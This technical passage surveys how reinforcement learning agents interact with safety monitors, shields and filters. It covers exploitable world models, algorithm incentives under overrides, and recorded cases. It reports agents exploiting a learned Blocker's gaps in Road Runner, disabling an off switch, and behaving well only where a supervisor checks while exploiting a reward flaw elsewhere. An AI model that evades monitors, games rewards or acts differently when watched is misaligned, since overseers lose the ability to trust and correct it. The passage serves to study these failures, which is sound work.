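The reverse does not work, because some reward hacking cannot be recast as an error in the transition model. Suppose one reward function favors pressing a left button and another favors pressing a right button, whatever the state. The two rewards rank the policies "always press left" and "always press right" in opposite orders, so the pair of rewards is hackable. But under either reward, each policy's return does not depend on where the buttons lead, so no error in the transition model could reverse the ranking.

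The two problems also differ when the policy set is finite, as it is if the designer allows only deterministic policies in a finite world. For rewards, there is then a proxy that ties some policies the true reward ranks differently but reverses no ranking, provided the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line (a condition the original statement missed and the later paper adds). Skalse and colleagues find this proxy by gradually changing the true reward into its opposite. Two policies must tie before they swap places, so the reward at the first tie can serve as the proxy. This works because any list of numbers can be a reward. Transition probabilities cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so there may be no such path between transition models.

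*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives an example with two states and three policies. One policy earns a reward in both states, another in neither, and the third in only one. Wherever the actions lead, the third policy's return falls between those of the other two. All transition models therefore rank the policies identically, so no pair of models is both non-equivalent and unexploitable.

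That defeats the general guarantee, although no model can be exploited at all on this policy set. Other finite sets do allow a harmless tie. If the car could also stay at home for 0 points, and the crash rate on the wet road were exactly 2%, both roads would really be worth 8 points. The model's preference for the wet road would then not reverse any real difference in value. Which finite sets allow this is an open question, and the car's original choice between two roads shows that a model can be exploited on a finite set too. The theorem no longer applies when a designer restricts a policy to deterministic actions, but the restriction gives no assurance against exploitation.

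### From rankings to permissions

A monitor permits or forbids policies instead of ranking them, so applying the definition to it requires an interpretation that the paper does not give. The obvious one is to score a policy 1 if the monitor permits it and 0 otherwise, then compare that score with whether the policy is really safe. By that test, the wet road is not a case of exploitation, because the monitor permits both roads and so scores them equally. A reversal requires the score and actual safety to rank two policies in strictly opposite orders, which would happen only if the monitor also forbade something safe.

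It makes more sense to use the monitor to rule out policies and then choose the one with the highest reward from those that remain. Let P be the set of policies the monitor permits and S the set that are truly safe. A policy exploits the monitor if it has the highest reward in P but is not in S. In the car example, P contains both roads and S contains only the dry one, and the policy picks the wet road because its reward is 10 instead of 8. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) separately describes how a learned model's wrong prediction can make an unsafe action appear acceptable and how optimization can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

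This version assumes that the reward does not account for the danger. If training deducts 100 points for every crash and the car crashes on 5% of its wet trips, a policy with enough experience will learn to prefer the dry road whatever the monitor permits. The assumption is reasonable when designers leave safety to the monitor, or when accidents are too rare to show up in training.

The translation also changes which errors matter. Wu and colleagues note that an inaccurate reward estimate can still improve a policy if it ranks the actions correctly, whereas an algorithm has to compare the estimated cost with a fixed limit. Suppose three plans have true risks of 2%, 4% and 8%, and a monitor with a limit of 5% estimates each risk at half its true value. The monitor ranks the plans correctly, so nothing is exploitable by the formal definition, yet it permits the plan with a risk of 8%. Another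 monitor with the same limit might estimate true risks of 1% and 2% at 4% and 3%. Reversing the order does no harm here because the true and estimated risks are all within the limit.

A sound model can therefore be exploitable in the formal sense while the shield built on it keeps its safety guarantee. If the car's monitor uses wet-road braking distances everywhere, it will slow the car down on dry roads and may rank a good dry route below a slower alternative. The car loses time, but the monitor still doesn't let it hit anything. The theorem shows that an imperfect model will rank some policies incorrectly, but it doesn't follow that a monitor must permit dangerous ones.

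### When a reversed ranking is harmless

Critics object that the ranking approach treats every reversal alike. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, say that requiring a proxy to be unhackable is clearly too restrictive. They argue that a good definition of reward hacking should count only behaviour whose true reward falls below a threshold. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* concedes much of this, saying that small, rare reversals are unlikely to raise real safety concerns. It offers a graded version, ε-exploitation, which counts a reversal only if the two policies' values differ by more than ε under each model. This version can be ruled out when the model is accurate enough and the planning horizon short enough.

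The size of a model's error is a poor guide to how badly it can be exploited. The paper compares several pairs of transition models in a world with three states, where no policy can earn more than 10. In one pair, the predictions for some action differ by 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest reversal is 0.66. In another pair, the predictions differ by at most 0.64, but the largest reversal is 4.35.

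The graded version has a weakness, because it ignores a reversal if the difference between the two policies is small in either the model or reality. Suppose the wet road paid 8.1 points instead of 10. In the model, it would be worth only 0.1 more than the dry road. In reality, with crashes on 5% of trips, it would be worth 3.1 and the dry road 8. With ε set to 1, this pair does not count as ε-exploitable, but an optimizer that follows the model would still take the wet road and lose 4.9 points on average. This situation is normal for a monitor, since it does not rank the policies it permits, and a small difference in reward can decide between a safe one and a dangerous one. A threshold on true harm, like the one Laidlaw and colleagues suggest for rewards, fits a monitor better.

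Whether a reversal does damage also depends on whether the policy reaches it. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) prove that the gap between the cost a world model predicts and the real cost is the sum of two model biases, each averaged over the states that the real system visits, so an error in a state that the policy never visits adds nothing to the gap. Skalse and colleagues note that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing flawed rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings. They also suggest weighting each reversal by the probability that training encounters it. For a policy trained alongside a monitor, that probability depends partly on what the learning algorithm does when the monitor overrides an action.

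## How learning algorithms respond to a monitor that overrides them

When a monitor overrides an action, the record of that step contains both the action the policy chose and the one the agent carried out. Suppose the car's policy chooses to hold its speed and the monitor brakes instead, delaying the car. The learning algorithm can count the delay against holding speed or against braking. This choice largely determines whether the trained policy takes the monitor into account.

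### A decision process with overrides

Langlois and Everitt (2021) define the modified-action Markov decision process in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. It adds to the Markov decision process a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. With no monitor, P_A(a | π, s) equals π(a | s), the probability that the policy chooses a. A pre-shield sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero and scales up the rest. A post-shield moves the probability of each blocked action to its replacement. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that this replacement is usually either a random safe action or the output of a failsafe controller.

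Because P_A depends on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who tests the policy in another situation, or inspects the inside of a neural network, before letting the agent proceed. The transition probabilities and rewards do not change.

### Two ways to avoid overrides

If overrides reduce reward, a policy can earn more by being overridden less often. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two strategies. A learning algorithm has an adversarial state incentive if it prefers policies that steer towards states where overrides constrain the agent less, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. It has an adversarial policy incentive if it prefers policies that avoid an override at the current step, either by choosing an action that doesn't trigger one or by making the policy look acceptable to whoever inspects it.

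They make the distinction precise with an influence diagram, a graph of which variables affect which. The monitor affects the reward directly, by changing what the agent does, and also through training, if training produces a different policy for a different monitor. Adapting the policy raises the reward only where these two paths meet. The diagram has a policy incentive if they meet before the policy's choice has affected any state, and a state incentive if they meet at a state or after one.

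"Adversarial" is a strong word for some of this behaviour. A car that slows down early so that the monitor doesn't have to brake is responding to a policy incentive, and a car that avoids a street full of delivery vans is responding to a state incentive. Both are driving more safely. But suppose the car can choose between two equally fast lanes, and in one of them its distance sensor overestimates distances by 2 metres. The monitor brakes later and less often in that lane, so a policy that loses time to overrides does better there. In all three cases the car has an incentive to avoid overrides, and whether this makes it safer depends on the monitor's accuracy. An agent playing the video game Road Runner did learn to get past its filter, as the next section describes.

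### What each algorithm converges to

Suppose the car comes to a fork. The side road earns 8 points. On the main road, the car can hold its speed for 10 points, ease off for 9 or brake for 6. The monitor always lets the car ease off, but when the car tries to hold its speed, the monitor makes it brake nine times out of ten. A policy that tries to hold its speed on the main road therefore averages 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.4 points.

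Q-learning, one of the oldest reinforcement learning algorithms, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves Q(s, a) towards

R + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where R is the reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over all actions a′. In Langlois and Everitt's version, a is the action that the agent executed. When the monitor brakes, the algorithm updates its estimate for braking, and the estimate for holding speed stays at 10. The maximum also includes actions that the monitor would block, so at the fork the main road looks worth 10 points. The car takes the main road, tries to hold its speed and averages 6.4.

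Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges in this way to the values of the process with no monitor, whatever form the overrides take. The proof requires the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often. A shield that always blocks an action violates this condition, so a table of estimates never receives data about that action. In the example, the monitor lets the car hold its speed one time in ten, which keeps the estimate accurate.

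A reward maximizer tries whole policies and keeps those that collect the most reward with the monitor running. Evolution strategies, which make random changes to a policy's parameters and favour the changes that score well, work roughly like this. In the example, a reward maximizer takes the main road and eases off, which scores 9 points. It has both incentives because it favours any change to the policy that raises the total reward, however the change does so.

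The Sarsa algorithm replaces the maximum in the Q-learning update with the value of one particular next action, Q(s′, a′). With a monitor present, a′ can be chosen in two ways. "Virtual Sarsa" draws a′ from the policy, as if the monitor would not interfere, and converges to the same values as Q-learning. "Empirical Sarsa" uses the next action that the agent actually executes. Its estimate for the main road includes the braking and comes to 6.4, so at the fork it chooses the side road, for 8 points. If the car ended up on the main road anyway, the policy would still try to hold its speed, because the estimate for holding speed comes only from times when the car did hold it. Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides at future steps but not at the current one, so it has only the state incentive.

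Empirical Sarsa may also never settle on a policy. In one of Langlois and Everitt's examples, action 1 earns 2 points, action 2 loses 2 points, and action 3 earns 1 point and lets the agent choose again. The supervisor replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the policy chooses action 3 with certainty. As long as the policy sometimes chooses something else, action 3 has the highest value, which pushes the policy towards always choosing it. Once it does, the supervisor's replacement reduces the value of action 3 to −0.8, and the policy should abandon it.

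### Safe interruptibility

Some designers want an algorithm that ignores overrides when it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, the operator shuts the robot down outside and carries it in. If the robot's learning algorithm treats these shutdowns as part of the task, the reward for outdoor work averages only 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although the operator prefers the outdoor work.

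Orseau and Armstrong call a policy safely interruptible if, in the long run, it acts as though no further interruption will happen, so that it neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them. They prove that Q-learning has this property and ordinary Sarsa lacks it. A small change to Sarsa, the one that defines Virtual Sarsa, gives it the property. In their scheme, each interruption takes effect with a probability below 1 that rises towards 1 over time, so that the agent keeps exploring. Langlois and Everitt's theorem extends the Q-learning result from interruptions to overrides of any kind.

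### The Simulation-Oversight experiment

Langlois and Everitt tested their predictions in an environment with three states: Choice, Sim and Real. In Choice, the agent picks whether to perform a task in simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. In either place, it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Honest completion earns 0 points in Sim and 2 in Real, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in Sim and 3 in Real. Aborting in any state loses 3 points.

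Whenever the agent enters Real, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in Sim. If the policy would choose "exploit", the supervisor forces the agent to abort. The supervisor's model thus relies on the policy behaving in Real as it does in Sim.

Langlois and Everitt trained each of four algorithms 100 times, for 10 million steps per run. For each algorithm, every run ended with the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the payoffs and the 10% chance of landing in the other state.

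| Algorithm | Picks | In Sim | In Real | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | exploits | tries to exploit, has to abort | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | exploits | tries to exploit, has to abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Sim | exploits | tries to exploit, has to abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | completes | exploits | 2.7 |

A policy that always picked Real and completed the task honestly would average 1.8. The first three algorithms started with that policy because of the order in which they broke ties, then learned one that earned less. The evolution strategy needed orders of magnitude more data than the others, but it found the policy that earns the most. That policy behaves well in Sim, where the supervisor looks, and exploits the flaw in Real.

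This is a clear case of targeting. Completing the task in Sim gives up a point each time, and doing so is worthwhile only because the supervisor judges Real by what happens in Sim. If the supervisor checked the action in Real directly, the policy would have to change. The evolution strategy had no information about the supervisor's method and used only the total reward of each policy it tried. However, the environment has only three states, and its designers built it to separate the four algorithms, so it shows that targeting can arise this way but gives little evidence of how often it does.

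Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the most preferable of the four, even though they earn the least. The supervisor repeatedly catches their policies, which makes the flaw in the reward function obvious, so the designer can fix it. The evolution strategy's high score would hide the same flaw. Their argument assumes that somebody reads the record of overrides and acts on it.

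Ignoring the monitor also gives only limited protection. If an algorithm converges to the same policy whatever the monitor does, changing where the monitor makes errors cannot change that policy, so the policy cannot be targeting those errors. But it can still run into them, as it would on the wet road if that road were faster.

### The cost of ignoring overrides

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes two small environments in which ignoring overrides has opposite effects. In the first, the agent has to pass through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the episode ends. It can disable the interruption by taking a longer path over a button, but the designers want it to leave the button alone. In the second, the agent can drink a flask of whisky on its way to a gold coin. The whisky is worth 5 points and the coin 50, but after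 drinking, the agent takes random actions most of the time and has trouble reaching the coin. The designers want it to walk around the flask.

In Langlois and Everitt's slightly modified versions of the off-switch and whisky environments, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch enabled but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. No algorithm got both right, because an algorithm that disregards an operator's interruptions also disregards the whisky's effect on its actions. It would likewise disregard a robot's damaged motor, which it ought to plan around.

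The designer can get both right by deciding case by case what to record. If the log for the whisky environment records the action the policy chose, Q-learning treats the random movements as part of the environment and learns to avoid the flask. This requires the override to depend only on the state and the chosen action. In the Simulation-Oversight experiment, the supervisor's interventions also depend on what the policy would do elsewhere, so no change to the log could turn them into ordinary transitions.

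### Training under a perfect filter

Much recent work on safety filters instead records the proposed action on purpose, so that the policy adapts to the filter. If the car's log records the proposed action, the value of holding speed falls from 10 to 6.4 while the value of easing off stays at 9, so Q-learning settles on easing off. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that such training loses no performance in the long run, provided the filter is perfect.

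Their definition starts from the largest set of states in which some policy can keep the system safe forever, written Ω*. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the system inside Ω*. A filter φ, which turns a proposed action a in state s into an executed action φ(s, a), is perfect if two things hold everywhere in Ω*:

1. φ(s, a) is safe for every action a.
2. φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

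The theorem has three parts. The system stays in Ω* throughout training, whichever algorithm does the learning. An algorithm that converges when trained on ordinary decision processes also converges on the filtered one. If a policy's return in the filtered process is within ε of the best possible, then running that policy through the same filter in the original process gives a return within ε of the best safe policy's.

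The third part follows from what a perfect filter does to each policy. It leaves every safe policy and its return unchanged, and it turns every other policy into a safe one. The behaviours available in the filtered process are therefore exactly the safe behaviours, and the best of them is the best safe policy. In the terms of the previous section, the set P of permitted policies equals the set S of truly safe ones, so there is no gap between them for a search to exploit.

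If a filter is merely too cautious, it violates only the second condition, and the policy loses some reward. A filter that lets a dangerous action through, like the car's filter on the wet road, violates the first condition. An algorithm that converges to the best policy in the filtered process will then converge to an unsafe policy if that policy earns the most reward, and better optimization won't prevent this.

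The theorem also requires training to start inside Ω*, the filter and the environment to stay the same over time, and the designer to keep the filter in place after training. Oh and colleagues recommend training and deploying with the most permissive filter available. That makes sense among filters that satisfy the first condition, but when the designer isn't sure the model is accurate, a more permissive filter is more likely to allow a dangerous action.

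Their experiments compared a valid filter with an approximate one by training policies for a simulated car on two tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, with five random seeds per method. The valid filter simulated the fallback manoeuvre at every step and checked that the car could stop, and training under it produced no safety violations. The approximate filter relied on a neural network's estimate of the safety value and let some violations through, though fewer than either of two standard methods without a filter. Policies trained with either filter matched or exceeded the returns of those standard methods.

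In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) apply the theorem to a humanoid robot with 29 joints. They state that it does not guarantee the safety of their deployed controller, because their learned filter only approximates a perfect one. Their policy trains on the task reward alone, so only the filter discourages violations. In a simulated task where the robot walks while avoiding a protected region, it had a 99.95% safety rate and retained 97% of the unfiltered return. It probably helped that the filter kept learning from new data, including unsafe and near-unsafe moments, as the policy changed. An error that the policy ran into could therefore become training data for the filter, which doesn't happen with a fixed monitor.

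### Robots that cooperate with their filter

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, trained four-legged robots to play a touchdown game in which each robot tries to reach the other's line first, and loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They first trained a safety filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. Then they trained the playing policy with the filter switched on, and kept the same filter for the actual games. They report that the policy learns to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides.

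The experiments compared policies trained with the filter with four kinds trained without it, which were tested both on their own and with the filter added afterwards. In the symmetric game, the policies trained with the filter won 76.5% of their matches, and the best of the others won 56%. Adding the filter afterwards made the other policies safer by up to 22.4 percentage points, but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. These policies kept proposing actions that the filter had to correct, and the corrections disrupted their play.

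The same comparison gives some evidence on exploitation, though the study wasn't designed to test for it. If training with the filter had taught the robots to exploit its errors, they should have broken the safety rules more often than policies that had never trained with it. In the symmetric game, the robots trained with the filter played safely in 90.0% of episodes, while the four other policies, with the filter added after training, did so in 84.3% to 91.5%. In a second game, with an attacker and a defender, the robots trained with the filter played safely in 87.9% of episodes and the others in 69.1% to 76.6%. These results show no sign of exploitation, likely because a violation loses the game, so exploiting an error in the filter rarely helps a robot win. The result may not extend to tasks where a dangerous action would earn reward and only the filter prevents it.

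The paper's theorem assumes that each player has a perfect filter, one that keeps the player's own robot safe whatever the opponent does and never overrides a safe action. If the two policies are in equilibrium in the filtered game, neither player can do better by switching to another safe policy. The real filter is not perfect, since one episode in ten still ended in a violation. In hardware trials against a human, the robot broke a rule in two of ten rounds as attacker and one of ten as defender. Wu and colleagues describe guarantees for imperfect filters as an open problem.

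### From tables to policy gradients

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a separate table entry for every state and action, and unlimited time to fill in the table. Modern agents use neural networks, which share parameters between states. Many of these agents also use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely when the return that followed it was higher than expected. One such method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trained the policies in *FAITH*, and a multi-agent version of it trained the touchdown robots.

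The result again depends on which action gets the credit. In the usual setup, the algorithm raises or lowers the probability of the proposed action according to the reward that the executed action earned. Like the reward maximizer above, it therefore moves towards higher reward with the monitor running, but it improves by small local steps and can get stuck. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares treating the filter as part of the environment with treating it as the last layer of the policy. It proves that the two views lead to identical updates at every step for methods such as A2C, a policy-gradient method that also learns the value of each state. The theory leaves out PPO because of that algorithm's additional modifications.

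The gridworld experiments of Leike and colleagues support the same conclusion. A2C learned to press the button that disables the interruption. Rainbow, a neural-network descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions as the tabular theory predicts, but only after the researchers changed its code to record the executed action. They also had to switch off a standard feature of Rainbow, learning from the rewards of several consecutive steps at once. With three-step returns, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky, so it was taking account of what happened to its later actions. An engineer who picks a relative of Q-learning and keeps the default settings may well get an agent that doesn't ignore overrides.

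A policy-gradient method that credits the executed action does not simply become Q-learning. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020), a gradient that fails to account for the filter's correction is biased in general. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, in one environment that favoured whichever actions the policy made unlikely. REINFORCE averaged −0.54, worse than the −0.46 of the algorithms that ignore overrides and the 0.55 of the evolution strategy. They left an explanation to future work, so the tabular results do not support a firm prediction for this case.

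Policy-gradient methods may also adapt to a filter less completely than a true reward maximizer would. A filter that picks the closest safe action can map many unsafe proposals to the same safe action, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. If a car proposes half throttle or full throttle and the filter reduces both to zero, both earn the same reward, so training does not favor the milder proposal. In an illustration with a simulated quadrotor, Markgraf and colleagues updated a deterministic policy 50 times using a learned estimate of each action's value, and the proposals never reached the set of safe actions.

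The common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes, often

w · ‖u − u_safe‖²,

where u is the proposed action, u_safe is the corrected one and w sets the strength. Markgraf and colleagues show that this steers the policy towards actions that trigger the filter less often. With an accurate filter, those are safer actions. With an inaccurate one, the penalty is also zero wherever the filter wrongly stays silent, so it adds to the incentive to go there. Of the car's two equally fast lanes, the one where the sensor reads 2 metres too long would then earn more even if the overrides themselves cost no time.

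## Recorded cases with shields, safety filters and runtime assurance

The clearest recorded case of a policy exploiting a safety monitor comes from the Atari game Road Runner. In other experiments, monitors failed even though no policy had trained against them, or policies came to rely on monitors that worked.

### Road Runner

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to train game-playing agents without a single catastrophe, even early in training. For the first four and a half hours, a human watched every frame, blocked any action about to cause a catastrophe and substituted a safe one. The agent also received a penalty for each blocked action. The researchers then trained an image classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate the human's decisions. They set its threshold to avoid missing catastrophes, accepting some false alarms. The Blocker replaced the human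 for the next 12 to 24 hours while the agent kept learning.

In Road Runner, the player scores points by eating birdseed while a coyote gives chase. Saunders and colleagues defined losing a life on level 1 as the catastrophe that the Blocker had to prevent. The player can easily avoid it by running away. But dying at the right moment sends the player back to repeat part of level 1, and an agent that has not mastered level 2 earns more points that way than by moving on. Researchers already knew that agents discover this trick, which they call the Score Exploit.

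An early version of the Blocker, trained on about 20,000 labelled frames, worked well at first. After 16 million frames of play, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no monitor. Videos showed that the Blocker still stopped the usual form of the trick, but the agent had found another, in which it moved along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. This position looks different from others in the game, which Saunders and colleagues presume is why the Blocker missed it.

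In the same run, the death rate also jumped several times before the agent found the corner, so the Blocker must have had other gaps. The agent's score fell during these jumps, which suggests that it was dying by accident. But it kept going to the corner because dying there earned points and the Blocker allowed it, so the corner deaths count as exploitation in the broad sense.

There is also some evidence of targeting, because the way the agent died changed with the Blocker's errors. When the Blocker stopped the usual trick, the agent switched to a variant that the Blocker missed. In preliminary experiments with an even earlier Blocker, the agent had found different gaps. However, nobody varied the errors deliberately to test for targeting. The agent needed no information about how the Blocker worked, because random exploration was enough to find the variant.

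The penalty for blocked actions couldn't discourage the new trick, because the agent received it only when the Blocker detected the danger. The agent learned with A3C, a policy-gradient method closely related to A2C, so its training took the monitor into account.

To repair the Blocker, Saunders and colleagues looked through the 20,000 frames, spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels, and retrained the classifier. The average death rate fell from one in 500 frames to one in 10,000. An agent with no monitor died about once in 200 frames. Part of the gap therefore came from human errors in the training data.

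The Blocker had no model of the game's dynamics. It took an image and a proposed action and estimated whether the human would have blocked that action, so its error was in recognizing danger. In the corner it treated a dangerous state like a harmless one, as a monitor with no variable for gas does with the light switch. A policy-gradient method learns only from which actions go through and the rewards they bring, so it should respond in the same way to a monitor with faulty equations. The Road Runner case makes that plausible but doesn't demonstrate it.

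The same method also worked in Pong, where the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. The Blocker learned to recognise this from 120 labelled examples, and then stopped every catastrophe by several agents that had played no part in its training. One of these agents had previously trained on a version of the game that rewarded entering the forbidden zone, but it found no gap in the Blocker to exploit.

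### A racing filter with the wrong model

A monitor can fail badly even if nothing has trained against it. In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) simulated a small race car on a track 50 metres long and 4 metres wide, cluttered with obstacles. A planner drove the car by sampling 50 random control sequences at each step and favouring those that scored best. The planner did not learn from experience, so it could not adapt to a filter.

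The study compared two filters. The first can be written as equations and uses a kinematic model that ignores tyre slip and the delay in the motor's response, both of which the simulated car had. The second learned its model from data on the car's actual motion. It counted a state as safe only if at least one of 22 emergency manoeuvres, simulated in the learned model, would keep the car clear of the obstacle. The researchers fixed all settings before testing each combination on 200 new layouts, and counted a run as unsafe if the car hit something or left the track.

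| | Unsafe runs at 3.5 m/s | Unsafe runs at 4.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 1 | 12 |
| Planner with kinematic filter | 58 | 70 |
| Planner with learned filter | 0 | 0 |

The kinematic filter was much worse than no filter. The planner rarely crashed by itself, so most of the accidents must have come from the filter's corrections, which would have been safe for a car that obeyed the kinematic model. On the wet road, by contrast, the monitor does harm by letting a dangerous action through. The kinematic filter's failure resulted entirely from errors in its model, and nothing in the system had searched for those errors.

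The learned filter also has a limit. At 6 m/s the front tyres run out of grip and the calculated effect of steering on safety changes sign, so the filter steers the car into the wall.

### The same car with less grip

A monitor can still help when its model is wrong. Vamsi and colleagues also lowered the friction between the tyres and the track from 1.0 to 0.85 and then to 0.70. The learned filter was unchanged and still assumed a friction of 1.0, so it overestimated the car's grip, like the monitor on the wet road. They ran 16 layouts at 4.0 m/s. At a friction of 0.85, the planner alone was unsafe on 3 layouts and reached the goal on 10, while the filtered system was unsafe on none and reached the goal on 13. At 0.70, the planner alone was unsafe on 7 and reached the goal on 6, while the filtered system was unsafe on 1 and reached the goal on 11.

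The filter's safety margins probably helped. It limits cornering to 80% of the grip available at normal friction, which the tyres can still deliver at a friction of 0.85 but not at 0.70. It also requires a safety score somewhat above zero, to allow for errors in the network that computes the score. When the filter cannot meet its safety constraints, it can relax them for a penalty. It did so on about 1% of steps with reduced friction, up from 0.16% at normal friction. Its limits on steering and acceleration always held.

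Sixteen layouts are too few for a firm conclusion. Even at the lower friction, a difference that large has about a 7% probability of arising by chance. The test also provides little evidence about exploitation, because the planner had not trained with the filter and friction fell everywhere on the track. The car therefore could not choose a slippery route over a dry one, and the margins only had to cover a uniform loss of grip.

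### Policies that depend on their monitor

A policy trained with a monitor can come to depend on it for safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes a shield that learns the dynamics during training, using a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. Early in training, when those uncertainties were still badly calibrated, the agent sometimes broke the safety rule. By the end, the violations had stopped, but the policy was still unsafe without the shield.

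In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to study this effect. They call an agent dependent on its monitor if, once in use, it cannot behave safely and successfully without it. The three simulated tasks were balancing a pendulum, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking one in three dimensions. In the docking tasks, the spacecraft had to arrive slowly enough not to crash, and the monitor enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft neared the target.

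The study compared training under four monitor designs with training without a monitor. Two designs switched to a backup controller, as in Simplex, and two made the smallest correction that kept the system safe. Within each pair, one used a safe set worked out in advance, and the other simulated the backup controller at every step. The researchers repeated each combination with ten random seeds and tested every finished policy 100 times, with and without the monitor.

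The table gives average success rates for agents trained with PPO under a Simplex monitor that simulated its backup controller. Some of the agents lost reward whenever the monitor intervened.

| Task | Penalty for overrides | Success with monitor | Success without monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | no | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | yes | 73% | 46% |
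| 3D docking | no | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | yes | 89% | 92% |

In two-dimensional docking, removing the monitor eliminated most of the agents' success. A policy can learn to dock by thrusting towards the target if the monitor always keeps its speed down. The averages obscure large differences between random seeds, because only some seeds produced agents that depended on the monitor. Hamilton and colleagues found this dependence more often with PPO than with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from stored experience. A penalty for overrides made dependence less likely but did not rule it out.

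Among the monitor designs, the Simplex version with a precomputed safe set was best at producing agents that could manage without it. Hamilton and colleagues think this is because it intervenes only at the last moment, which leaves the agent more freedom to explore. Across the study, though, agents that trained without a monitor and were penalized for each violation were consistently among the best performers when tested alone. Such training is possible only where violations do no real damage, as in a simulator.

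### Removing the shield in Snake

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, found the same effect in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each snake tries to eat its own apples before its opponent does, or to cut the opponent off. The shield is probabilistic, but it runs during play. While a snake travels down a corridor, the shield calculates the collision risk of each direction at the next junction, given the other snake's possible moves. It always leaves the safest direction open, however high the risks are.

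The agents learned by deep Q-learning, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a lookup table. Some trained without a shield, some with one, and some with an "informed" shield that also penalized the agent 100 points for every blocked action. The table shows how often the trained policies won in 1,000 games, for agents whose rewards encouraged them to take risks and cut off the other snake. In the right-hand column, every policy played under a shield with a 1% threshold.

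| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, 1% threshold | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, 1% threshold | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% threshold | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four policies did about equally well, and none lost through a collision. Without it, the agents trained under a shield won less often. In most experiments they also caused more safety violations than agents trained without one. An exception was a more cautious type of agent, for which a strict informed shield reduced violations considerably.

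A shield that blocks every dangerous action also removes the experience that would teach the agent to avoid those actions. A blocked action never leads to a crash or a bad reward, so it can look as good to the agent as a safe one. Penalties for blocked actions did not fully solve this. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties fall on actions that might lead to a collision several moves later, which makes it harder for the agent to learn which action causes the crash.

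Dependence can also persist after an agent has learned the rule. In Pong, the agent trained with the Blocker kept attempting the forbidden move about once in 100,000 frames, long after it had mastered the game. Saunders and colleagues found that the probability its network assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it has learned about situations it no longer encounters. When they stopped training the agent, the attempts became rarer or ceased.

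### Why dependence is not exploitation

A policy that depends on a monitor is unsafe when the monitor is off, while a policy that exploits one is unsafe when it is on. In the Snake experiments, the shield prevented every collision in the final games, so the agents had evidently not found an error in it and were relying on it to be correct. The Road Runner agent exploited the Blocker's errors and died while the Blocker was running.

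Switching the monitor off, as Hamilton and colleagues did, tests only whether a policy depends on it. A policy that exploits the monitor could even look independent in this test. When the Road Runner agent waited in the corner, the Blocker did not intervene, so switching it off would have changed nothing there. To look for exploitation, a tester has to leave the monitor on and count the accidents that still happen. Even then, an accident may only mean that the policy ran into one of the monitor's errors by chance.

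Designers can also deliberately let a policy depend on its safety filter. Oh and colleagues keep the filter in place after training, so their policy does not need to learn the safety rule. This does no harm if the filter is accurate and stays on.

If the monitor has a gap, however, dependence on it makes the consequences worse. Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry on the wet road. A policy that has learned to brake for itself with 60 metres to go will stop in time, but a dependent policy leaves the braking to the monitor, which acts too late. The dependent policy isn't targeting the monitor's error, since it would drive the same way if the monitor were right about this road and wrong about another. But it no longer brakes early enough on its own to make up for that error.

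### Training under a simplified model

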